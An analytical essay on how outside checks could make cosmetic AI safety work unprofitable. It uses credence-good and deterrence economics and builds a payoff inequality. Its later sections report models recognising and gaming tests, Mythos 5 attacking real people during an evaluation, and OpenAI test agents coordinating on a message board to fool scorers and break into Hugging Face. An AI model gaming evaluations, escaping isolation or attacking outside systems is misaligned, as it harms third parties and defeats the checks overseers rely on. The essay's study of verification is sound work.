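# How outside checks could make cosmetic AI safety work unprofitable

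## Real and cosmetic safety work, and five ways to tell them apart

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, spend money on keeping those systems from doing harm. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and study their inner workings. The harms they try to prevent range from a system giving one user bad advice to a system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The companies publish much of this work, and it earns them trust.

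Real safety work is spending that is meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm and has a fair chance of doing so. Cosmetic safety work is cheaper activity that earns a company a reputation for safety but does little to make harm less likely. People also call it symbolic work or safety-washing.

One example is the safety framework, a document in which a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if it finds them. Suppose two companies publish frameworks with nearly the same wording. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the first company holds it back until the safeguards are ready, and nobody in sales can overrule that. At the second, the chief executive may move the threshold or release the model anyway. Until a model crosses the threshold, outsiders see two similar documents and praise them about equally,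 even though only the first company has taken on the risk of a costly delay.

Actual frameworks fall somewhere between these two. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical review of the three best-known ones, credits the companies with the new step of naming thresholds at which they say they will hold a model back. But each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests, grades its own compliance and can revise the text, and OpenAI added a clause that lets it loosen its requirements if a rival ships first. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay hostile to Anthropic, says the company removed its commitment to pause from its framework in February 2026. Anthropic added a roadmap of nonbinding goals, recurring risk reports and outside expert review in certain cases. These changes aren't enough to call the new version cosmetic, because a company might sincerely conclude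 that pausing while others continued wouldn't reduce anyone's risk, and a frank risk report can be real safety work. But the new version leaves more to the company's own judgement, which outsiders find hardest to inspect.

### Why a company buys a reputation for safety

Customers are the obvious reason, because a business that lets an AI agent write code or act inside its systems takes on part of the risk if the agent misbehaves. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, written for prospective investors, lists damaged trust among business customers as one consequence of a failure, along with lawsuits, tighter regulation and slower deployment. It also describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand, so the company has more to gain than most from a reputation for safety, and presumably more to lose.

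A reputation for safety also attracts staff. The news site The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has since resigned, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation. Anthropic gives investors the same message. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes the company's legal structure on the cover as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility.

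Whether a reputation for caution helps a company with regulators seems to depend a good deal on who is governing. Officials will probably listen to a company they trust, and may write lighter rules for it. But Anthropic warned in the same filing that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

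Another motive is protection after an accident, when customers, journalists and judges ask whether the company was careless or unlucky. A long record of visible good works may incline them towards bad luck, so that fewer customers leave and the penalties are milder. Scholars of corporate responsibility call this reputational insurance. Cosmetic work can provide it as well as real work can, so long as the audience cannot tell them apart, and the company with the most dangerous product needs it most. Such a record could also backfire, since people may be angrier at a company that had promised them safety than at one that never mentioned it.

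### Where the word safety-washing came from

Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety write. Scholl modelled it on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' word for companies misleadingly presenting themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. The post opens with the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California but many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl added that the source of this story might itself be misleading. The post's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

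Scholl did not treat greenwashing as pure fraud. Hotels save on laundry by putting up signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that these signs do slightly more good than harm, and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. Cosmetic safety work may also do a little good, and the people who do it may be sincere.

Six months later, *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) listed some forms the practice might take. A company can concentrate on whichever approach to safety is most convenient for it. It can say "safety" when it means that its chatbot is polite or unbiased. It can start a safety team and show it to reporters but give it little power. Vaintrob also described the economic damage, which is that a company has less reason to do safety work if the label alone wins public approval. This hurts honest companies too, because they pay for the work and get no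 more credit than anyone else.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) has since defined the word in a narrower, technical sense, as presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. The researchers examined benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that scores on many so-called safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer can therefore accurately report a better safety score just by building a more capable model.

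### Safety as a credence good

Economists studied a similar problem in car repair and medicine long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) sorts goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them, and can judge a wine after drinking it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence goods, in 1973. Buyers often cannot judge the quality of these goods even after using them, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) make this central to their definition.

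Car repair is the standard example. The car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed a new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) therefore opens with the advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. It also cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one than doctors and their relatives were, apparently because doctors and their families can better judge the advice to have surgery.

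Two remedies recur in this literature. Under what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call verifiability, the customer can observe what the seller did and prove it in court, as when a mechanic leaves the old part in the trunk. Under liability, the seller pays if a cheap treatment fails to fix the problem. They show that ordinary price competition is enough to keep experts honest if either remedy is in place, all customers look alike to the seller, and it is wasteful to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another. Every earlier model they reviewed had assumed one of the two remedies, often implicitly. Without either, a seller can do the cheap job and charge for the expensive one, which closely resembles cosmetic safety work.

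AI fits the pattern fairly well. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) points out that users can see a model's price and speed but often can't judge its reliability or the eventual cost of its errors, even after using it. Its model of competition between two AI providers therefore includes costly certification and users who only partly understand what a certificate means. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that consumers cannot directly evaluate aviation software and will have the same trouble with complex machine learning models. If consumers cannot assess the risk, they cannot pay more for the safer product or put pressure on the company that spends too little on safety.

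Askell and her co-authors objected that if customers wait and count accidents to judge a model's safety, both they and the public are exposed in the meantime. For rare disasters, the count is also weak evidence. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and another has a tenth of that chance. The riskier model gets through ten years without a catastrophe about 90 percent of the time, and the safer one about 99 percent of the time. These chances are so close that ten years without a catastrophe tell a customer almost nothing about which model they bought.

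The comparison with the garage fails in two ways. First, many of the people an AI system might harm never bought it, so they can't respond by refusing to buy. Second, a mechanic knows whether the car needed a new part, but an AI company may not be able to see the true quality of what it provides. In economists' models of credence goods, the seller is generally an expert who can see the quality and chooses whether to be honest about it.

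### Cosmetic work in good faith

Anthropic has told investors in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. In a passage that Nolan quotes, the company wrote that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are (roughly, how far they pursue what their developers intend) "may decline as a result". The models also perform a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a flaw in a model could damage the work meant to find it.

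Cosmetic work could come out of this without anyone lying. Suppose a team trains a model until it passes a test for honesty. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to behave well when it recognises the test, and the score is the same either way. The team publishes its result in good faith and the company gets the credit, but the chance of harm may hardly have changed. Financial pressure can also lead to cosmetic work. Managers who must choose between two plausible projects will be tempted by the one that delays no product, and they can sincerely believe their reasons for choosing it. The State of AI relays remarks from the *Wall Street Journal* in which Coxon described safety work at Anthropic as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving.

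So even if outsiders could establish that a company is sincere, that would not settle whether its safety work is real. A check by the company's own staff would not settle it either, because they share the company's blind spots and are paid by it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They want outsiders to examine how a company builds a system as well as the finished product. Inspectors do this with medicines and nuclear plants, whose safety nobody can judge from the final result alone.

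### Five verification levers

A verification lever is an arrangement that lets outsiders learn whether safety work is real, or penalizes the company when it is not. Few exist for AI so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. It also argues that asking companies to publish more will not fix this by itself, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

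Deep access for auditors lets outside assessors examine a company's records and its models' inner workings, and question its staff, instead of relying on its published claims. They judge whether the safety work does what the company says it does, and customers, investors or regulators act on their report. Mandatory incident reporting requires a company to tell a government office when something dangerous happens, such as a model escaping its controls. The office can then investigate, or warn other companies about the same fault. Protected disclosure lets employees who know that their company's safety work is cosmetic tell a regulator, or in some cases the public, and the law forbids the company to punish them for it. Whoever receives the account decides whether to pursue it. Legal liability lets people whom a system has harmed, or a state acting for the public, take the company to court,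 where their lawyers can demand internal documents. A judge or jury decides whether the company pays. Finally, repeatable outside evaluations let anyone qualified, such as a university group or a rival company, run the same test on the same model and check the company's result. If their result differs, they publish the discrepancy, and buyers and officials can act on it.

These arrangements differ in what they do with information. Auditors and repeatable evaluations can reveal facts that nobody knew before, including the company. Incident reporting and protected disclosure mostly spread what somebody inside already knows, so they work well against concealment but poorly against honest error, since an engineer cannot report a flaw that no one has noticed. Liability chiefly makes a company pay more if it is found out. It can reach even a company that fooled itself, though usually after the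 harm, and much depends on the rule that courts apply. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reported growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, as well as doubts about whether it would work and worries about its effect on open-source AI.

Whether cosmetic safety work is profitable depends on how likely someone is to find the fault and how much the company loses if they do. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes two events from October 2026, one relevant to each factor. Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about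 how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. No court has tested their claims yet. To win, they will have to show both what OpenAI said about ChatGPT and what ChatGPT does, which is the kind of fact that auditors and outside testers are meant to find.

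## When cosmetic safety work pays

A company that cares only about profit will respond to an auditor's report or a state's lawsuit with real safety work only if cosmetic work has become less profitable. A short inequality shows when that happens. It combines standard ideas from the economics of deterrence and the theory of how well a test tells two things apart. The inequality is an illustration and does not come from a study of any AI company, and its dollar figures are round guesses.

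*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. The chance of conviction and the size of the punishment both deter them. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine. Because police and courts are expensive, while a fine only transfers money, Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state does best to catch very few and punish them heavily.

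*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that must protect personal data under Indian law. A company complies if compliance costs less than the expected loss from a sanction, which is the chance of the sanction times its cost. In the book's illustration, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, and skimping carries a 15 percent chance of losing 3.5 billion rupees in fines and reputational damage. The expected loss from skimping is 525 million rupees, so the company complies. It would still comply if the chance were 3 percent.

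This rule assumes that a company knows whether it has complied and is never punished if it has. But in AI safety, a company can spend heavily in good faith and still release a dangerous system, and an evaluator can flag a safe one as dangerous.

### Building the inequality

Suppose a company can do either real or cosmetic safety work before releasing a system. Both earn it the same reputation at first, because customers can't tell them apart. Real work costs K more. It produces a safe system with chance a, which is below 1 because real work can fail. Cosmetic work does so with chance b, which is above 0 because a company that did very little can be lucky.

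With probability v, outsiders then check the system and their result reaches the people whose trust the company wants. The check flags an unsafe system with probability t and wrongly flags a safe one with probability f. If a flag becomes public, the company loses L.

After real work, a check can flag the system for two reasons. The system may be unsafe and the check catches it, which has chance (1 − a)t, or the system may be safe and the check is wrong, which has chance af. Together these come to t − a(t − f). The same sum for cosmetic work is t − b(t − f). The difference between them is (a − b)(t − f), which is how much more often a check flags cosmetic work than real work. Multiplying by v and L turns this into the money that real work saves the company on average. Real work therefore pays better only if

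**v(a − b)(t − f)L > K**

The left side minus K is the payoff gap, and cosmetic work is profitable when this gap is negative. The quality gain from real work is a − b. The test separation, t − f, is how well the check distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| v | chance that a check takes place and its result gets out | 0.25 |
| a | chance that real work produces a safe system | 0.7 |
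| b | chance that cosmetic work does | 0.3 |
| t | chance that a check flags an unsafe system | 0.6 |
| f | chance that a check flags a safe system | 0.2 |
| L | loss from a public flag | $1,000 million |
| K | extra cost of real work | $80 million |

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that do real safety work, 30 have unsafe systems. A check of all 100 flags 18 of those and 14 of the 70 safe systems, or 32 in total. In a second group of 100 companies that do cosmetic work, 70 have unsafe systems, and the check flags 42 of those and 6 of the 30 safe systems, or 48 in total. If only a quarter of companies face a check whose result becomes public, the chance of a public flag is 8 percent after real work and 12 percent after cosmetic work. If each public flag costs a company $1 billion, the expected losses are $80 million and $120 million. Real work therefore reduces expected losses by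 $40 million but costs $80 million more to do, so cosmetic work leaves a company $40 million better off.

The chance of an effective check may be lower than one in four. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that no current mechanism can confirm with confidence that AI companies' safety claims are accurate. The values of a, b and L are even harder to estimate, and the evidence on them needs a separate discussion.

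Under the simpler rule for data protection, real work would have been easily the more profitable choice. If real work always produced a safe system, cosmetic work never did, and the check never flagged a safe system, real work would save 0.25 × 0.6 × 1,000, or $150 million. False alarms reduce the saving to $100 million, which still exceeds the extra cost of real work. The uncertain link between the work and its result reduces it further, to $40 million. Someone who ignored that link would conclude that the penalties were already large enough.

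### A harsher check is not always a better one

Suppose that after a scandal, evaluators start to flag anything doubtful. They catch 90 percent of unsafe systems instead of 60, but they also flag 50 percent of safe ones instead of 20. The test separation is still 0.4, and the left side of the inequality is still $40 million. The evaluators can truthfully report that they catch 50 percent more unsafe systems, but companies have no more reason than before to switch to real safety work.

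Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit the economist Ivan Png with the point that wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence. Acquitting the guilty lowers the expected penalty for an offence, and convicting the innocent reduces what people gain by obeying the law. Deterrence therefore depends on how much more often the guilty are convicted than the innocent. Medical tests depend on the same kind of difference. A test that gives a positive result equally often for sick and healthy patients is useless, however many sick patients it finds.

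A model of journalism gives a very similar result. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether news coverage alone could make developers build safe products. In the model, a careful news outlet judges a developer correctly with probability q, and its readers use only the products it recommends. If all users are readers, the payoffs imply that safe development is worthwhile only when (2q − 1) times the value of a customer exceeds the extra cost of safety. The factor 2q − 1 is the test separation of an outlet that is equally accurate about safe and unsafe developers. If the outlet is right 90 percent of the time, the extra cost of safety must be below 80 percent of a customer's value. At 60 percent accuracy the limit falls to 20 percent, and at 50 percent it is zero.

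### Why a large penalty may not make up for a weak check

Because the factors multiply, one factor close to zero makes the whole left side small. If a check flags 60 percent of unsafe systems and 58 percent of safe ones, and the other numbers stay the same, real work saves $2 million. Publishing every result would raise that saving to only $8 million.

Becker proposed making up for a low chance of conviction with a heavier punishment. In theory that would work here too, if L rose to $40 billion. But a company cannot lose more than it has, and Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. The honest company would also risk this loss, because a check this poor would flag its system nearly 59 percent of the time. Even with only a quarter of checks reaching the public, its expected loss would be almost $6 billion.

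For smaller changes, v and L are interchangeable. Doubling either one in the base case raises the left side to $80 million, which equals K. In practice, v and L may not be interchangeable. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence, and showed that this would be true of offenders who like risk. An AI company close to bankruptcy might behave like one of these offenders, since its owners have little left to lose from a larger penalty.

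A small quality gain can also make real work unprofitable, and outsiders can do less about it. Suppose the check is perfect and everyone sees the result, so that v and t − f both equal 1. Real work then pays only if (a − b) × 1,000 exceeds 80, so the quality gain must be above 0.08. If real work raises the chance of a safe system from 30 percent to 35 percent, it saves $50 million and costs $80 million. Cosmetic work is then $30 million more profitable, even though nobody has misjudged any system.

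If the company's safety team does not know which methods work, its best efforts may do little more than cosmetic ones, making a close to b in the inequality. Managers also decide based on the quality gain they expect, so they won't fund a method that would help a great deal if they believe it hardly helps.

### The option of saying nothing

A company can also make no safety claims and do neither kind of work. Comparing this option with the other two requires the full cost of each kind of work and the value of the reputation it earns. Suppose cosmetic work costs $20 million and real work $100 million, so the difference is still $80 million. Expected losses from public flags add $120 million to the cost of cosmetic work and $80 million to the cost of real work, for totals of $140 million and $180 million. If silence costs nothing and a reputation for safety is worth less than $140 million,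 the company does neither kind of work.

Improvements to a check can push a company towards silence even as they make real work more attractive relative to cosmetic work.

| Change to the base case | Left side ($ million) | Payoff gap ($ million) | Reputation must be worth more than ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −40 | 140 |
| Flags more unsafe systems (t = 0.8) | 60 | −20 | 175 |
| Stops flagging safe systems (f = 0) | 60 | −20 | 125 |
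| Flags more of both (t = 0.9, f = 0.5) | 40 | −40 | 215 |
| Results get out twice as often (v = 0.5) | 80 | 0 | 260 |

Catching more unsafe systems and ending false alarms narrow the payoff gap by the same amount. But catching more unsafe systems makes it riskier to make any safety claim, while ending false alarms makes it less risky. Similarly, Polinsky and Shavell argue that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking up useful activities at all.

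*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) shows how the threat of an audit can silence companies. In its model, a company has two projects, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment, and the manager may or may not know the results. The manager can keep a failure quiet but cannot lie about it. If the company announces one success and says nothing about the other project, an activist investigates and may punish it for hiding a failure. A larger expected penalty always reduces this kind of greenwashing. Some companies respond by disclosing everything, but others "clam up" and disclose nothing.

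Companies go silent when they have good prospects and poor information about their own impact. The public already expects them to do well, so they gain little by announcing a success and lose a lot by admitting a failure. Their silence is also believable, because outsiders know that managers may not have learned the results. When the penalty is high enough to rule out greenwashing and managers learn half of their results, a company with one success and one failure goes silent if its projects succeed more than two-thirds of the time. If managers learn 90 percent of their results, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. Better internal measurement therefore makes an audit threat more likely to produce openness. The parallel with AI is imperfect because Lyon and Maxwell study what companies disclose, not which projects they choose to carry out.

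Something like this happened in Canada. In 2024, days before a law against greenwashing received royal assent, a coalition of the country's six largest oil sands producers removed all its environmental claims from its website, National Magazine reported. The coalition blamed vague rules. A lawyer who advises energy companies told the magazine that the vast majority of companies had withdrawn or heavily revised their disclosures. The government later proposed to loosen the law and told The Narwhal that it wanted to address a "trend" of silence. Since March 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*, claims about a business's environmental record have needed "adequate and proper substantiation", but no longer have to follow an internationally recognised method.

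A greenwashing scholar was less sympathetic in Corporate Knights, pointing out that the companies could have offered evidence for their claims. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because a company with a good record and nervous lawyers looks much like one with nothing to show. If most of the claims the companies removed were empty, the law at least partly worked.

Staying silent about safety costs a company little only while checks are limited to companies that make claims. If checks reached silent companies equally often, their systems were no safer than after cosmetic work, and a flag cost them just as much, silence would cost $120 million. Cosmetic work would then pay better than silence once a reputation was worth more than $20 million. A company that promised nothing would probably lose less when a check flagged it, so the true threshold would lie somewhere between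 $20 million and $140 million. A rule that binds every developer can therefore stop companies from using silence to avoid checks, but real work still has to pay better than cosmetic work.

### What the inequality leaves out

The company in the calculation has no rivals. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy deals with errors like toxic replies and unqualified advice, not catastrophes, and assumes that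 more safety spending always makes accidents rarer, so the model doesn't show how competition affects cosmetic work. Competition may well encourage such work, since a company that stays silent while its rivals advertise their safety could lose customers.

The calculation also covers a single release, whereas customers usually deal with the same company many times. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can pay to check a developer's conduct in each round. Users who always check abandon an unsafe product after one round, so the developer loses all their later business. Repeated dealings can therefore make L much larger than the loss on one sale, but they can also make v smaller, because users who come to trust a developer check less often. In the model, safe and widely used systems emerge when the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the extra cost of safety and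 users can still afford an occasional check.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that this loss of vigilance can run in cycles. Once careful journalism had made products safe, users stopped paying for it, and unsafe developers returned until the journalism was worth paying for again. But 38.6 percent of more than a million starting mixes of users and developers ended with every developer making unsafe products and every user refusing them. A value of v that looks adequate just after a scandal may not last.

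Some managers care about safety for its own sake. In the base case, those willing to give up more than $40 million in profit would choose real work anyway. The payoff gap measures how much their concern for safety costs the company. It also measures how much pressure they will face from investors who do not share that concern.

The check in the inequality evaluates the finished system, not the work behind it. If an auditor could see directly whether the work was real, the left side would no longer include a − b, so it would rise to $100 million in the base case and exceed K. But the auditor would first have to know what real work looks like, which is difficult for the same reasons that a − b is uncertain. Courts can add damages to the company's losses, which need a separate term because a company may owe damages even if no check flagged its system.

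Finally, L depends on the audience. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* reports later research by Lyon, which found more greenwashing among companies that were expanding or needed a regulator's permission for a new project. Lyon's explanation was that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". An AI company likewise has several audiences, and a report that loses it a government contract might hardly interest people who use its chatbot for recipes. Checks also differ in whom they reach, since a confidential audit may inform a regulator but not customers.

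## Why safety is hard to judge even inside the company

In the base case, a system is 40 percentage points more likely to be safe with real safety work than with cosmetic work. No AI company could measure the true figure for its own work, even if every record were open and every employee were willing to talk. The same gaps in knowledge make outside checks less accurate.

### Rare harms and small samples

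A clean record is weak evidence of safety for a company's own testers, as it is for its customers. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a failure has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If a team runs 10,000 tests and sees no severe failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If customers use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 severe failures a day.

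The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and Anthropic found that this assumption can fail badly. In four incidents, its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found no further case as serious, which works out to one incident for every 120 million transcripts. Yet when its researchers rebuilt the rare situation behind the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time.

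Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us". The auditing had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain, and it considers building tests that represent how a model behaves in use to be an open research problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before release, calls tests for misalignment "still nascent". Finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is much harder than finding out what it can do.

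### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may lead the model to behave better than it would in use. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

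A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, and there is less evidence about how it acts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

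*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added one line saying that the environment measured behaviour, the model cheated in 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task and with one change of wording, and called it very tentative.

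If the effect is general, it weakens every check that relies on watching a model behave. Suppose unsafe systems recognise half of all tests and then behave just as a safe system would. In the base case, the chance of flagging an unsafe system falls from 60 to 40 percent, while safe systems are still wrongly flagged 20 percent of the time. The test separation halves, which the company's own testers may not notice, and the amount that real safety work saves the company also halves, from $40 million to $20 million.

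Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it thinks nothing it does is real. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

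Newer Claude models behaved better in this kind of scenario. Anthropic and UK AISI have both studied the models closely, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' greater awareness that they were being tested. Better training would mean Anthropic's safety work had a real effect, whereas greater awareness could have raised the scores without making the models any safer.

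### No agreed measure of what research achieves

When tests can't settle whether a method works, a company has to rely on its experts' judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far such experts agree. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study then checked how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance.

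| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| 92 selected pairs of proposals, other researchers | 77% |
| 92 selected pairs of proposals, best AI model | 60% |

Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The table's last two rows show how often others agreed with that researcher. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models and was the only one that clearly beat chance.

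The 77 percent figure therefore describes unusually clear cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, 53 percent is probably the better guide, and that is close to no agreement. Experts who agree could also be wrong. The study counted one confident researcher's opinion as the "correct" answer, and it had no way to find out which proposals would really have reduced risk.

The field may know more than these figures suggest. The researchers sometimes judged work outside their specialty, and a finished project with results may be easier to assess than a plan. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found its text confusing or didn't know of earlier work, problems that more time and care might fix. But 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21 percent from different views of how to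 weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

Despite this, a manager has to set a budget. If one adviser expects a project to deliver the full quality gain of 0.4 and another expects nothing, the manager might reasonably plan on 0.2. That halves the expected saving from real work in the base case, to $20 million. If models also recognise half of the tests, the saving falls to $10 million, compared with an extra cost of $80 million.

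Companies also describe the overall danger mostly in words. A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this partly with Anthropic's own alignment assessment, and lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Such a judgement may be sound, but it can't be compared with the previous year's precisely enough to show what the research budget achieved.

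### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, because OpenAI later reported that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

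Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents ended up sharing an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

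OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July.

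The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible only on 20 July, while following up another internal alert. That was a week after the break-in ended and eight weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI already had software that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, for signs of misconduct. But the company had used it mostly on internal coding work, not on research workloads. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what had happened. An alert did reach people on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

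OpenAI also searched old training records and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led up to the incident. In some cases the training had rewarded it. No one had looked for this pattern in the records before.

Even afterwards, investigators disagreed about the agents' goal. OpenAI says they tried to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that believes the first account might concentrate on hiding the answers, which would do little to stop agents from fooling the scorer.

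### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes managers don't know what their staff know. This was part of OpenAI's trouble before July, when people in different teams had seen pieces of the problem but leaders had not put them together. Incident reporting, protected disclosure or an auditor's interviews with engineers could get the facts to someone with the authority to stop a test. But the staff on call on 27 June had many of the relevant facts and misjudged them, and a regulator who received the same alert might have misjudged it too.

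In other cases, the staff don't know whether their methods work, although someone could find out. Anthropic could have run the missing exercise before release, and OpenAI could have searched its training records in the spring. Auditors with access to those records can use them to answer new questions, and outside evaluators can try situations the company's testers never thought of. Even preparing material for outsiders may help. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a break-in from January 2026. The company came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

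Safety is hardest to judge when the whole field lacks the necessary knowledge. Nobody, including outside auditors, yet knows how to build tests that reliably predict a model's behaviour in use, or how much a given research programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe. UK AISI, one of the most experienced outside evaluators, committed to monitoring its evaluations in real time only after agents in one of them had acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks.

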